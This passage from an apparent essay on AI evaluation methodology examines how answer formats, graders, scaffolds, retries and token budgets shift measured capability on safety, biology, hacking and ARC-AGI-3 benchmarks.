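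This criterion gives an odd result for GPT-4, however. The model may simply remember which letter follows which in the normal alphabet, but it has to look up the order in a scrambled one. If the lookup fails, the demand counts as auxiliary, because lookup played no role in the earlier success. Lewis and Mitchell could agree and say this proves their point, since it means the earlier success depended on memory. By finding the fault, researchers learn what to repair, but not how much ability the original success showed.

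In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin define capability in terms of attempts rather than parts: roughly, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. The conditions include prompts, sampling settings and the software around the model. A model is "trying" if the best explanation of its output is that it is aiming at the task, which does not require it to have a mind.

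One proposed test of whether an output is a real attempt at the task is to vary the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the question is reworded to use "the sum of". A model instructed to answer 57 to every question fails this test, so its correct answer earns no credit. The evaluator discards the outputs that were not attempts, measures how often the rest succeed, and repeats this under different conditions.

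Asking whether the model attempted the task sorts some of the disputed failures quite well. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model that writes "I'll stop here" after 50 moves has not attempted the full list of 255, so the evaluator discards the run. A model that writes out all 255 moves and breaks a rule at move 90 has tried and failed. A model that does 1-back when asked for 2-back compares each letter with the previous one instead of the one two back, so its score is not evidence for or against its ability to do 2-back.

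The account has two weaknesses when applied to dangerous capabilities. The first is that inability can look like not trying. A model that cannot keep track of the letter two places back will give answers that do not depend on that letter, as will a model that is not trying. Excluding those answers makes the remaining score too high. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. The second weakness is that "some conditions" could include almost any amount of help. GPT-4 with a code tool meets the definition for scrambled alphabets, but the definition sets no point at which the tool, rather than the model, deserves the credit. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating very complex scaffolds as part of a new model, but which scaffolds are complex enough remains a matter of judgment.

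### Which claim is the test meant to support?

Like the command format in a hacking test, each of the disputed steps is auxiliary to one claim and essential to another:

| Failed step | Auxiliary to the claim that a model can… | Essential to the claim that a model can… |
|---|---|---|
| Finding letters in a scrambled alphabet | work out the rule behind an analogy | apply the rule in an unfamiliar alphabet without tools |
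| Keeping to the 2-back rule | retrieve a letter from two places back | monitor a long series of letters without reminders |
| Writing every move without a slip | describe a method for the Tower of Hanoi | carry out a long procedure without tools |

Much of the disagreement in the three disputes comes from people defending different kinds of claims. Lawsen showed, on a few trials, that models could produce a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Shojaee and colleagues showed that models could not reliably carry out such a method in text. These findings are compatible, and neither supports a general statement about whether the models "can reason".

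Safety evaluators have to be just as specific about what "unaided" means, because an agent working without human help may still have a computer. If it can write Lawsen's short program and has an interpreter, it can solve the 15-disk puzzle without human help by running the program to generate all 32,767 moves. A test that withholds the interpreter would underestimate what that agent can do.

The same reasoning does not apply to every long task. A short program can solve the Tower of Hanoi because the rules fix every move in advance. An agent breaking into a network has to choose each step based on what the last one revealed, and no program written at the start can do all of that. Staying accurate over hundreds of steps is therefore part of the dangerous capability, and a model that keeps making mistakes is less dangerous, at least until someone gives it a way to notice and correct them.

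## Multiple choice and open answers in safety tests

Even a question with a one-word answer requires more of a model than knowing the answer. The model has to pick the answer from a list or come up with it unprompted, and then write it in a form that the grader, usually a short program or another model, can read. Suppose the question is which planet has the hottest surface, and the model knows that it is Venus. Each common format gives it a different way to fail:

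| Format | What the model has to do | How a model that knows the answer can score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Match Venus to its letter and write the letter | It writes "I can rule out Mercury, so Venus", and the grader records the letter "I" |
| Cloze (the evaluator compares the probabilities of fixed answers) | Give "Venus" a higher probability than the other names | "Mercury" is also a metal and a more common word, so it gets the higher probability |
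| Multiple response (choose every true statement) | Judge all the statements correctly | It is right about Venus but wrong about the moons of Mars |
| Open answer, matched by a program | Produce "Venus" and nothing else | It writes "Venus, at about 465 °C" |
| Open answer, graded by another model | Produce the answer in any wording | The grading model believes that the answer is Mercury |

### Graders that misread answers

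A grading program can mistake the pronoun "I" for a multiple-choice answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared ready-made software frameworks for building agents and found a gap of 48 percentage points between two of them on questions about AI. With one framework, the models answered with a single letter. With the other, they wrote long replies such as "I can determine that...", and the grading program recorded the "I" as their answer. Once the program accepted only the letters listed as options, the gap fell to 15 points.

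In the same comparison, no model ever chose "unknown" on BBQ, a test of social bias in which that is often the right answer. The software had left the answer options out of the prompt, which made the models look severely biased. Gringras found both mistakes only by reading what the models had received and written.

A grader can also penalise one model more than others. Llama 4 tended to reason at length before answering, so a grader that took the first answer it found would often pick up an intermediate step. Taking the last answer instead raised Llama 4's BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models.

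Government testers have had similar trouble. Gringras's earlier summary of the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same maths problems and got different scores. The institutes traced the difference to how they extracted the answers and how many tokens they allowed the model.

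### Scaffolds and safety benchmarks

Gringras had set out to study scaffolds. The main study, which Gringras preregistered, compared direct questioning with three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks, using 60,112 scored answers from six models: Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. (Gringras added Mistral and the final version of the sycophancy benchmark after the original registration.)

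All four benchmarks mainly measure behaviour, and none tests a dangerous capability. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, the sycophancy benchmark tests whether it goes along with a user's opinions, and XSTest/OR-Bench tests whether it refuses the right requests. TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions, which depends partly on knowledge.

Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average score. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other added a critic that reviewed the model's answer. The third, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It split each question into sub-questions, used separate model calls to answer them, and combined the results. The calls answering the sub-questions almost never received the multiple-choice options, although the final call did.

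Gringras then ran a version that included the answer options in every call. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. Much of the apparent decline in safety therefore probably came from the missing options, though the new version also changed the prompt in other ways.

Several of Gringras's preregistered predictions failed:

- Scaffolds would make models answer "unknown" more often on ambiguous BBQ questions. The critic did, but the step-by-step scaffold did not.
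- The critic would make models refuse more harmless requests. Refusals rose from 30.9% to 32.0%, which was not statistically significant.
- Scaffolds would not affect TruthfulQA. Map-reduce lowered the score by 19.3 points and the critic raised it by 4.1.
- Safety would fall steadily as scaffolds became more complex. It stayed nearly level and then dropped with map-reduce.

The prediction that the critic would reduce sycophancy held, but the improvement was only 2.1 points.

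### The same questions in two formats

Gringras ran a separate experiment on format because of the missing options. Five of the models, all except Gemini, received 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form, and Gringras collected 4,400 answers. The experiment included two knowledge tests for comparison, one about AI and one about academic subjects (MMLU). Gringras fixed the design in advance but did not preregister it, and treats the results as exploratory.

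| Benchmark | Mainly measures | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Behaviour | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Behaviour and knowledge | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Behaviour | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | Capability | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | Capability | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Higher scores on the behaviour tests mean safer answers. The answer format changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% in multiple choice and Opus scored 42.1%, but with open answers Opus scored 75.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%.

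A program graded the multiple-choice answers and another model graded the open ones, so these differences do not come from format alone. A lenient grading model could account for some of the gains on the behaviour tests. Equal leniency on MMLU would have raised that score too, but each benchmark had its own grading instructions, so leniency may have varied. The result for facts about AI is weak evidence because it rests on only ten questions.

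The BBQ gap has also shrunk, from 16.2 points in Gringras's earlier summary to 4.8. The open-answer score stayed at 99.2%, while the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. About four fifths of the remaining gap comes from questions whose passage contains the answer, and these test reading as well as bias.

The MMLU result is the most relevant to dangerous-capability evaluations, and guessing explains part of it. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that scores 85.4% would then know 80.5% of the answers, so guessing accounts for about 5 points of the 9-point gap. Some questions also made little sense without their options. Leaving out three whose wording referred to a list reduced the gap under direct questioning from 8.8 to 6.0 points. The raw difference therefore overstates the evidence that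 recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

Earlier models seem to have been more sensitive to format. According to Gringras's review, one group found that reordering the options changed accuracy by 13% to 75% across a set of benchmarks. Aidar Myrzakhan and colleagues found that scores fell by about 25 percentage points when they replaced multiple choice with open questions. Gringras's 9-point drop on MMLU is much smaller, but the studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough. The newer models also rarely broke the required layout. In the format experiment, the program failed to extract an answer from only 10 of 2,200 multiple-choice replies. For the stronger models released since, a badly written grader is probably a bigger risk than a model that cannot follow the layout.

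### Tests of hazardous biology

Designers of a benchmark for hazardous knowledge cannot simply publish hazardous questions and answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions by experts in biology, chemistry and computer security, covering knowledge that is related to hazardous information or leads up to it. The designers removed sensitive material. They wanted a public test that a computer could grade, partly so that researchers could check whether they had removed such knowledge from a model. Multiple choice suits such a test because a program can grade the answers and the model never has to write out a procedure.

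Models can often find the right option in a multiple-choice test without seeing the question. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of keeping hazardous biology out of a model's training data, gave three models only the answer options from WMDP's biology questions. They scored about 50%, when random guessing would give 25%. Memorisation cannot explain the result for at least one of them, Llama 3.3, because its training data reportedly ends before the benchmark came out.

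The wording of the options can give away the answer. The instructions for checking questions in *SALUTE* (2026), a benchmark of military knowledge, warn against options that stand out because they differ in length or specificity, copy words from the source, or name a different type of thing from the rest. Even without such clues, a model that knows biology may answer correctly without seeing the question, by recognising the only true option or working out what the question must have been.

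*Deep Ignorance* removed the questions that models could exploit in this way, leaving 868 of the 1,273 biology questions. The remaining questions are a better check on whether filtering worked, because a model that had learned no hazardous biology could still score well on the full set.

Recent open models score between 78% and 86% on the full set of biology questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). If a model could get 25% by guessing, a score of 78% would mean it knows about 71% of the answers. If it could get 50% from the options alone, the same score would mean it knows about 56%. These rough estimates show how much the result depends on what a model can score without knowing the answers.

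High WMDP scores are also weak evidence that a model could help someone in a laboratory, because a person whose experiment has failed must find the explanation without four options to choose from. A low score is more informative, provided the model can handle multiple choice. An easy format is therefore useful for ruling out a capability, even though it overstates what some models can do.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work. It covers methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one developer's tests of its model, the recommended format gives four to ten statements per question, and the model must mark every one correctly to get the point. Random marking would therefore succeed on only about 6% of questions with four statements and 0.1% of those with ten.

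The same rule hides partial knowledge. Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions that do not need images. If every question had six statements and the experts judged each independently, they would have judged about 77% of the statements correctly. Judging 90% correctly would give a score of 53%. A modest improvement in knowledge can therefore raise the score sharply, as in the invented example of models A to D. Evaluators could avoid this by also reporting how many individual statements a model judges correctly.

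Leaving out the images also changes the test. The full benchmark has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, and the Beam report warns against treating its text-only results as performance on the full benchmark. Interpreting a photograph may be an auxiliary demand if the concern is a model that advises an experienced virologist, who could describe the photograph to it. A novice may not know what to describe, so the model's ability to read the image is part of the help it gives.

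### Giving every model the same practice

Multiple-choice tests can also underestimate what a model knows when it has had little practice with the format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But developers had begun adding instructions and question-and-answer material to the training data, so the newer models might simply have had more practice at such tests.

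The proposed remedy was to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models then shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. The older models, many of which had been scoring no better than chance, improved much more than the newer ones.

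To test whether practice could cause such a gap, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave some copies of the older models practice and left others as they were. The practised copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Further training for both groups reduced the lead to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

The newer models' lead on MMLU nearly disappeared under cloze scoring. ARC and HellaSwag, which usually use cloze scoring, had shown almost no difference between newer and older models, but rewriting them as multiple choice produced gaps of 12.0 and 11.4 points. The newer models were therefore better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more. Like the older models, Hu and Frank's small models had trouble with multiple choice, in their case choosing between numbered sentences.

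The case is weaker for maths, because 600,000 examples may teach a model both mathematics and what the test requires. Another problem, noted by Wang and Heckel (2026) in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, is that the result depends on the practice material. One model's score on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points with the dataset they used.

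Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. After training on it, the model answers each of the benchmark's other questions several times, and further training rewards it for giving its most common answer. This nearly eliminated an average gap of 27 points between a 7-billion-parameter maths model and versions with extra reasoning training. One version, trained on the output of a stronger model, stayed ahead, so practice did not explain all of the differences.

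Wang and Heckel also found that base models did poorly on a medical diagnosis test when tested directly but about as well as doctors after this training. The training uses the test questions themselves, without their answers. To check that the models were not just adapting to those questions, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a maths benchmark and tested them on the other half, where they did almost equally well.

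*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 study, applied equal practice more widely. Without it, benchmarks often ranked the models differently. In a post, Zhang (2026) reports that the average agreement between rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so on average two benchmarks put about three quarters of all pairs of models in the same order. Zhang and colleagues still recommend direct testing to measure how a model performs as released, and practice to estimate what it could achieve after adaptation.

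Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually need to know both. They could give a model practice on ordinary science questions before testing it on WMDP, which would make it familiar with multiple choice without teaching it hazardous biology. The ARC and HellaSwag results suggest this would work, since practice on other multiple-choice questions removed the gap there. But equal practice is designed for comparing models fairly, and an attacker who can train a model has no reason to limit training to the same amount or to harmless material.

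## A hacking benchmark on which scores rose from 29% to 95%

Attackers can get more out of a model without training it, by giving it better tools, a different prompt and more tries. Researchers measured how much this can help on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a hacking practice site at high-school level. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle, the player must find a hidden string of text, called the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or a set of files. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a program can score it.

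### Four scores and four conclusions

*Language Agents as Hackers* (2023) introduced the puzzles. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100, and the researchers concluded that language agents had "rudimentary cybersecurity knowledge" but could not perform multi-step tasks out of the box.

In March 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, or 29%, in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The best version did only slightly better than an open model, Lemur-70B-Chat, according to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024). Google's technical report on the models, *Gemini* (2023), says that in its capture-the-flag tests the stronger models solved entry-level challenges, but all the models "struggled with challenges involving longer-range exploration and planning".

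Talor Abramovich and colleagues scored 72 out of 100 in September 2024 with an agent called EnIGMA, and attributed the result to its special tools for working with interactive programs. Three months later, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%) without such tools in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. They concluded that earlier studies had understated the models' capabilities, and that language models had surpassed the high-school level in hacking.

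These percentages come from different sets of tasks. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that no longer existed, and repaired the flag format in another. GPT-4's original score of 40 out of 100 would be 47% of the remaining 85 if it had solved none of the excluded tasks. EnIGMA's 72 out of 100 would be between 67% and 85%, depending on how many of the excluded tasks it had solved. The lead over EnIGMA may therefore be as small as 10 percentage points instead of 23.

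The exclusions matter less for the comparison with Gemini 1.0. According to Turtayev and colleagues, Google left out the same 15 tasks and seven more. Even if Gemini had solved all seven, its score would have been only about 36%. Those exclusions would leave 78 tasks, not the 81 in the reported score, and nobody has explained the difference.

### What changed when the model stayed the same

The model is a bigger problem for that comparison, because Turtayev and colleagues used OpenAI's models, which were newer than Gemini 1.0. But they also ran one of them, GPT-4o, in the original setup:

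| Setup | Tries per task | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| Original agent | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| Redesigned agent | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| Redesigned agent, with a stronger model (o1-preview) writing the plan | 5 | 81 (95%) |

GPT-4o initially solved about as many tasks as Gemini 1.0 and ended up solving three times as many. Allowing ten tries instead of one added 17 solved tasks. The redesign added another 36, even though the agent had half as many tries, and the stronger planner added two.

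The original agent could issue only ten commands per puzzle. It saw only its last five commands and 500 characters of each result, so it would do poorly at long exploration with any model. The redesigned agent saw its full history and had 30 turns. It wrote its reasoning before each command and paused once to make a plan. It also had more software installed and used an OpenAI feature that keeps a model's output in the required format.

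To find out which of these mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one part of the final agent at a time:

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model (GPT-4o mini) does everything except the planning | 71 | 10 |
| Original command format | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No extra software | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| Each command may run for 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
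| GPT-4o writes the plan | 79 | 2 |

The command format had the largest effect of anything except the model, and it is the clearest auxiliary demand in the list. The turn limit had caused some equally uninformative failures, in which agents found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it.

Losses of two to four tasks may be chance, because the same agent often solved a puzzle on one try and failed it on the next. The losses do not add up to the 36 tasks that the redesign gained. Some parts can probably make up for the removal of others, and Turtayev and colleagues never tested removing only the written reasoning or only the full history, although they considered the written reasoning their most important improvement.

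GPT-4o might also have remembered some answers from its training data, since agents occasionally submitted flags that belonged to other puzzles. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to guess flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those puzzles may have been easy. Without those nine, the score is still 95% (72 out of 76). Memorization also doesn't easily explain why the same model did so much better in one setup than in another.

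For GPT-4o, the setup and the extra tries therefore account for 53 of the 55 additional tasks. There is no equivalent figure for Gemini 1.0, the model that Google evaluated, because nobody has published a retest of it in the new setup.

GPT-4o's gain is a poor guide to what Gemini's would have been. *InterCode* (2023), which describes the software behind the benchmark, also tested models on writing database queries. With a single attempt, GPT-4 succeeded 9.1% of the time and an older Google model, text-bison-001, 11.5%. With up to ten turns and feedback after each, GPT-4 rose to 73.7% and the Google model only to 12.9%. An evaluator who had seen only the single-attempt scores would have wrongly ranked the Google model higher. In log odds, the gap between the two conditions is 3.3 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for the Google model. Hu and Frank found larger demand gaps in weaker models, but here the stronger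 model had the larger gap, because it could use the feedback to correct its mistakes.

### The value of another try

If a model succeeds on 40% of tries and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92.

This formula applies to a single task. A benchmark score of 40% could mean that the model has a 40% chance on every task, or that it always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more tries don't help. GPT-4o's results were between these extremes. With a 31% chance on every puzzle, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten tries, but it solved only 51%. The redesigned agent solved most of the others, so ten tries in the original setup gave little idea of what GPT-4o could do in a better one.

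Counting the best try suits threats where the attacker can recognise success and loses little by failing, such as searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer. It often doesn't suit breaking into a monitored network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Suppose each try succeeds 40% of the time and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack. The chance of success within five tries is then about 57%, compared with about 92% if failures never end the attack and 40% if they always do.

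Recognising a successful answer can also be the hardest part of a task. Someone following a model's laboratory advice may need weeks to find out that one answer was wrong, so five different answers are of little use without a way to choose between them. For such threats, evaluators should report the success rate on a single attempt, or have the model choose its best answer and score only that one.

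### Project Naptime

In June 2024, Google's security researchers had criticised another hacking benchmark, Meta's CyberSecEval 2. Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe their retest of several models on it and Project Naptime, a scaffold for finding security flaws in software. The benchmark's test gave a model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would make it crash or misbehave. The model had to reply with only the input and could not write out its reasoning or run the program. Meta's researchers concluded that language models had "a ways to go" and that current models were unlikely to disrupt this kind of hacking.

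Human experts do not work like this. They form a hypothesis, test it and revise it. Naptime therefore gave models room to reason, up to 16 steps per try and tools for reading the code, running small calculations and watching the program as it ran. It also checked automatically whether an answer worked. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Test | Model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
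|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Memory corruption, repaired | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption, repaired | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

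Glazunov and Brand report improvements of up to twentyfold. That figure compares GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.05 in Meta's paper, from one try, to its score of 1.00 in Naptime, from ten or more tries. The improvement is fivefold when both setups allow twenty tries and about 35-fold when both allow one. Ratios are unstable when the lower score is close to zero, so the scores themselves are more informative.

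On the buffer-overflow tests, tools raised scores far more than extra tries did. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with Meta's prompt and twenty tries, but even that overstates its ability, because every success was a partial solution that a model could reach by luck if its answers varied enough.

The memory-corruption tests are less clear. GPT-4 Turbo's score with Meta's prompt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 when Glazunov and Brand improved the detection of crashes, which changed only the grading. Some programs also had an unintended easy way to crash, and removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. On a single try, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools than without them. Using the tools requires chaining several commands without a mistake, which was especially hard for smaller models, so a scaffold can add auxiliary demands while removing others.

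The smaller models also had trouble understanding the buffer-overflow task. Meta's prompt left out that they needed to exploit a flaw, and so did Naptime's at first. Adding one sentence to explain this raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with twenty tries from 0.26 to 0.72. The model had been failing partly because it misunderstood the question, as the children did in Piaget's task.

Glazunov and Brand rejected Meta's evidence but partly agreed with its conclusion. They thought that models could do "rather basic" research on security flaws, but would have to improve substantially before they affected professionals' daily work. A benchmark always contains a flaw to find, but much of the real job is deciding where to look. But Willison reports in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, soon used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used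 database program. With Meta's original prompt, the same model had scored 0.02 on the buffer-overflow tests after twenty tries.

### The same problem in a 2026 model

The models in both hacking cases are several generations old, and Turtayev and colleagues called InterCode-CTF too easy back in 2024. But the setup still makes a large difference to the best models, for example in their scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test.

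The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes simple puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1%.

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%, so the choice of setup also affects which model looks strongest.

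The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had criticised the standard setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores. It reports that each change helped but gives a score only for both together, so the figures do not show which one mattered more.

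ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It later ran both setups itself on GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* support OpenAI's explanation:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
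| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored higher with the adapted setup and no reasoning effort than with the standard setup and maximum effort, and the adapted runs were cheaper. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap between the best scores shrank from 37 points to 30, but this does not show that the newer model is less affected by the missing memory. Its adapted score could not rise above 100%, so any improvement with the standard setup had to narrow the gap.

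### Does a tailored setup reveal capability or supply it?

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the sceptical side. It says that "an assembled system" scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, completed all the levels with a scaffold built by Nvidia. If the right software can improve a model's score that much, perhaps the software deserves the credit.

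One way to check is to look at what the setup contains. OpenAI's adapted setup contains no rules, hints or strategies for the games, and everything it carries forward comes from the model's own work, which is good evidence that the setup reveals a capability. The evidence for the redesigned hacking agent is more mixed, because its extra software included a program with ready-made methods for a common type of encryption puzzle, and that program supplied part of some solutions. But without any of the extra software, the agent solved only three fewer tasks, so the software explains little of the rise.

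Evaluators can also check whether the tools give away the solutions by keeping the setup and changing the model. On a single try at the buffer-overflow tests with Naptime's tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.04. If the tools had contained the solutions, the weaker model should have done much better. This check can miss help that only a strong model can use, such as an expert manual, so it does not replace inspecting the tools' contents.

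A high score can also come from trying many setups and reporting the best one. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call this "benchmaxxing". An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should try many setups, since an attacker will, but the best setup's score will be partly luck. Running that setup again on new tasks removes the luck. Luck cannot account for ARC Prize's result, where the adapted setup scored at least 35 points higher at every level of effort.

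Which of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores is more useful depends on the purpose. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and 70.3% is the better measure of how well the model plays when it must do so. For a safety evaluator, losing the model's reasoning after every move is an auxiliary demand, because no attacker would impose it. According to TNW, the adapted setup uses documented features that any developer can switch on.

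Few attackers, however, could build a scaffold that takes specialists months. If the scaffold contains expert knowledge, the model's score with it overstates what the model can do alone, but an attacker who has both is just as dangerous. An evaluator would then need to estimate who could build or obtain the scaffold, and revise the estimate if its makers publish the code.

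## Token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

A token budget can end a run just before it succeeds, as the turn limit did for some agents on InterCode-CTF. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models, measured how much these budgets lower scores.

An agent uses up its token budget quickly because it rereads its history at every step, and AISI counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history. After 50 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but the agent has processed about 2.5 million. After 100 steps it has processed about 10 million. Some scaffolds slow this growth by replacing older steps with a summary (compaction), but a task with several hundred steps can still take tens of millions of tokens.

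### What a stopped run shows

Let *T* be the number of tokens a model would need to finish a task, and *B* the budget. If *T* is at most *B*, the model finishes and the evaluator learns *T*. Otherwise the run stops at *B*, and the evaluator learns only that *T* is larger. Statisticians call this a censored observation. For example, if a patient is still alive when a five-year medical trial ends, doctors know only that the patient survived for more than five years. But while every patient eventually dies, a model may be unable to finish a task with any number of tokens.

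In this invented example, a model attempts ten tasks with two different budgets:

| Task | Time for a human expert | Tokens the model needs | Budget of 2.5 million | Budget of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 0.1 million | Solved | Solved |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 0.3 million | Solved | Solved |
| 3 | 20 minutes | 0.5 million | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 1 million | Solved | Solved |
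| 5 | 1 hour | 2 million | Solved | Solved |
| 6 | 2 hours | 4 million | Stopped | Solved |
| 7 | 4 hours | 9 million | Stopped | Solved |
| 8 | 6 hours | 15 million | Stopped | Solved |
| 9 | 12 hours | 30 million | Stopped | Solved |
| 10 | 20 hours | Cannot do it | Stopped | Stopped |

The model scores 50% with the smaller budget and 90% with the larger one. With the smaller budget, tasks 6 to 10 all end when the tokens run out, although the model was more than halfway through task 6 and could never have done task 10. The evaluator can conclude only that the score without a limit would be between 50% and 100%. The larger budget narrows this to between 90% and 100%.

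Average token use on solved tasks can also make a small budget look sufficient, because it leaves out every task that needed more than the budget. With 2.5 million tokens, the model uses an average of 0.8 million on the tasks it solves, less than a third of the budget.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, includes six hacking tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the cap, so the number of tokens a task requires also depends on the model.

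### Why the longest tasks run out first

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of AISI's hacking puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, and a token cap that is generous for short tasks will cut off long ones.

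AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. From a minute to an hour, the tokens rise about a thousandfold while the time rises only 60-fold. That is steeper than AISI's formula allows, so the figures are rough at best. The comparison leaves out tasks that no agent has solved. If some of these need more tokens than anyone has allowed, the true relationship may be steeper.

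The time a task takes a human is a poor guide to the token budget an agent needs for that particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation (0.32) between experts' ratings of how long coding tasks would take and the tokens agents used. About 11% of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. Very few tasks in the study were rated at over four hours, so it does not contradict the trend AISI found across a much wider range of task lengths.

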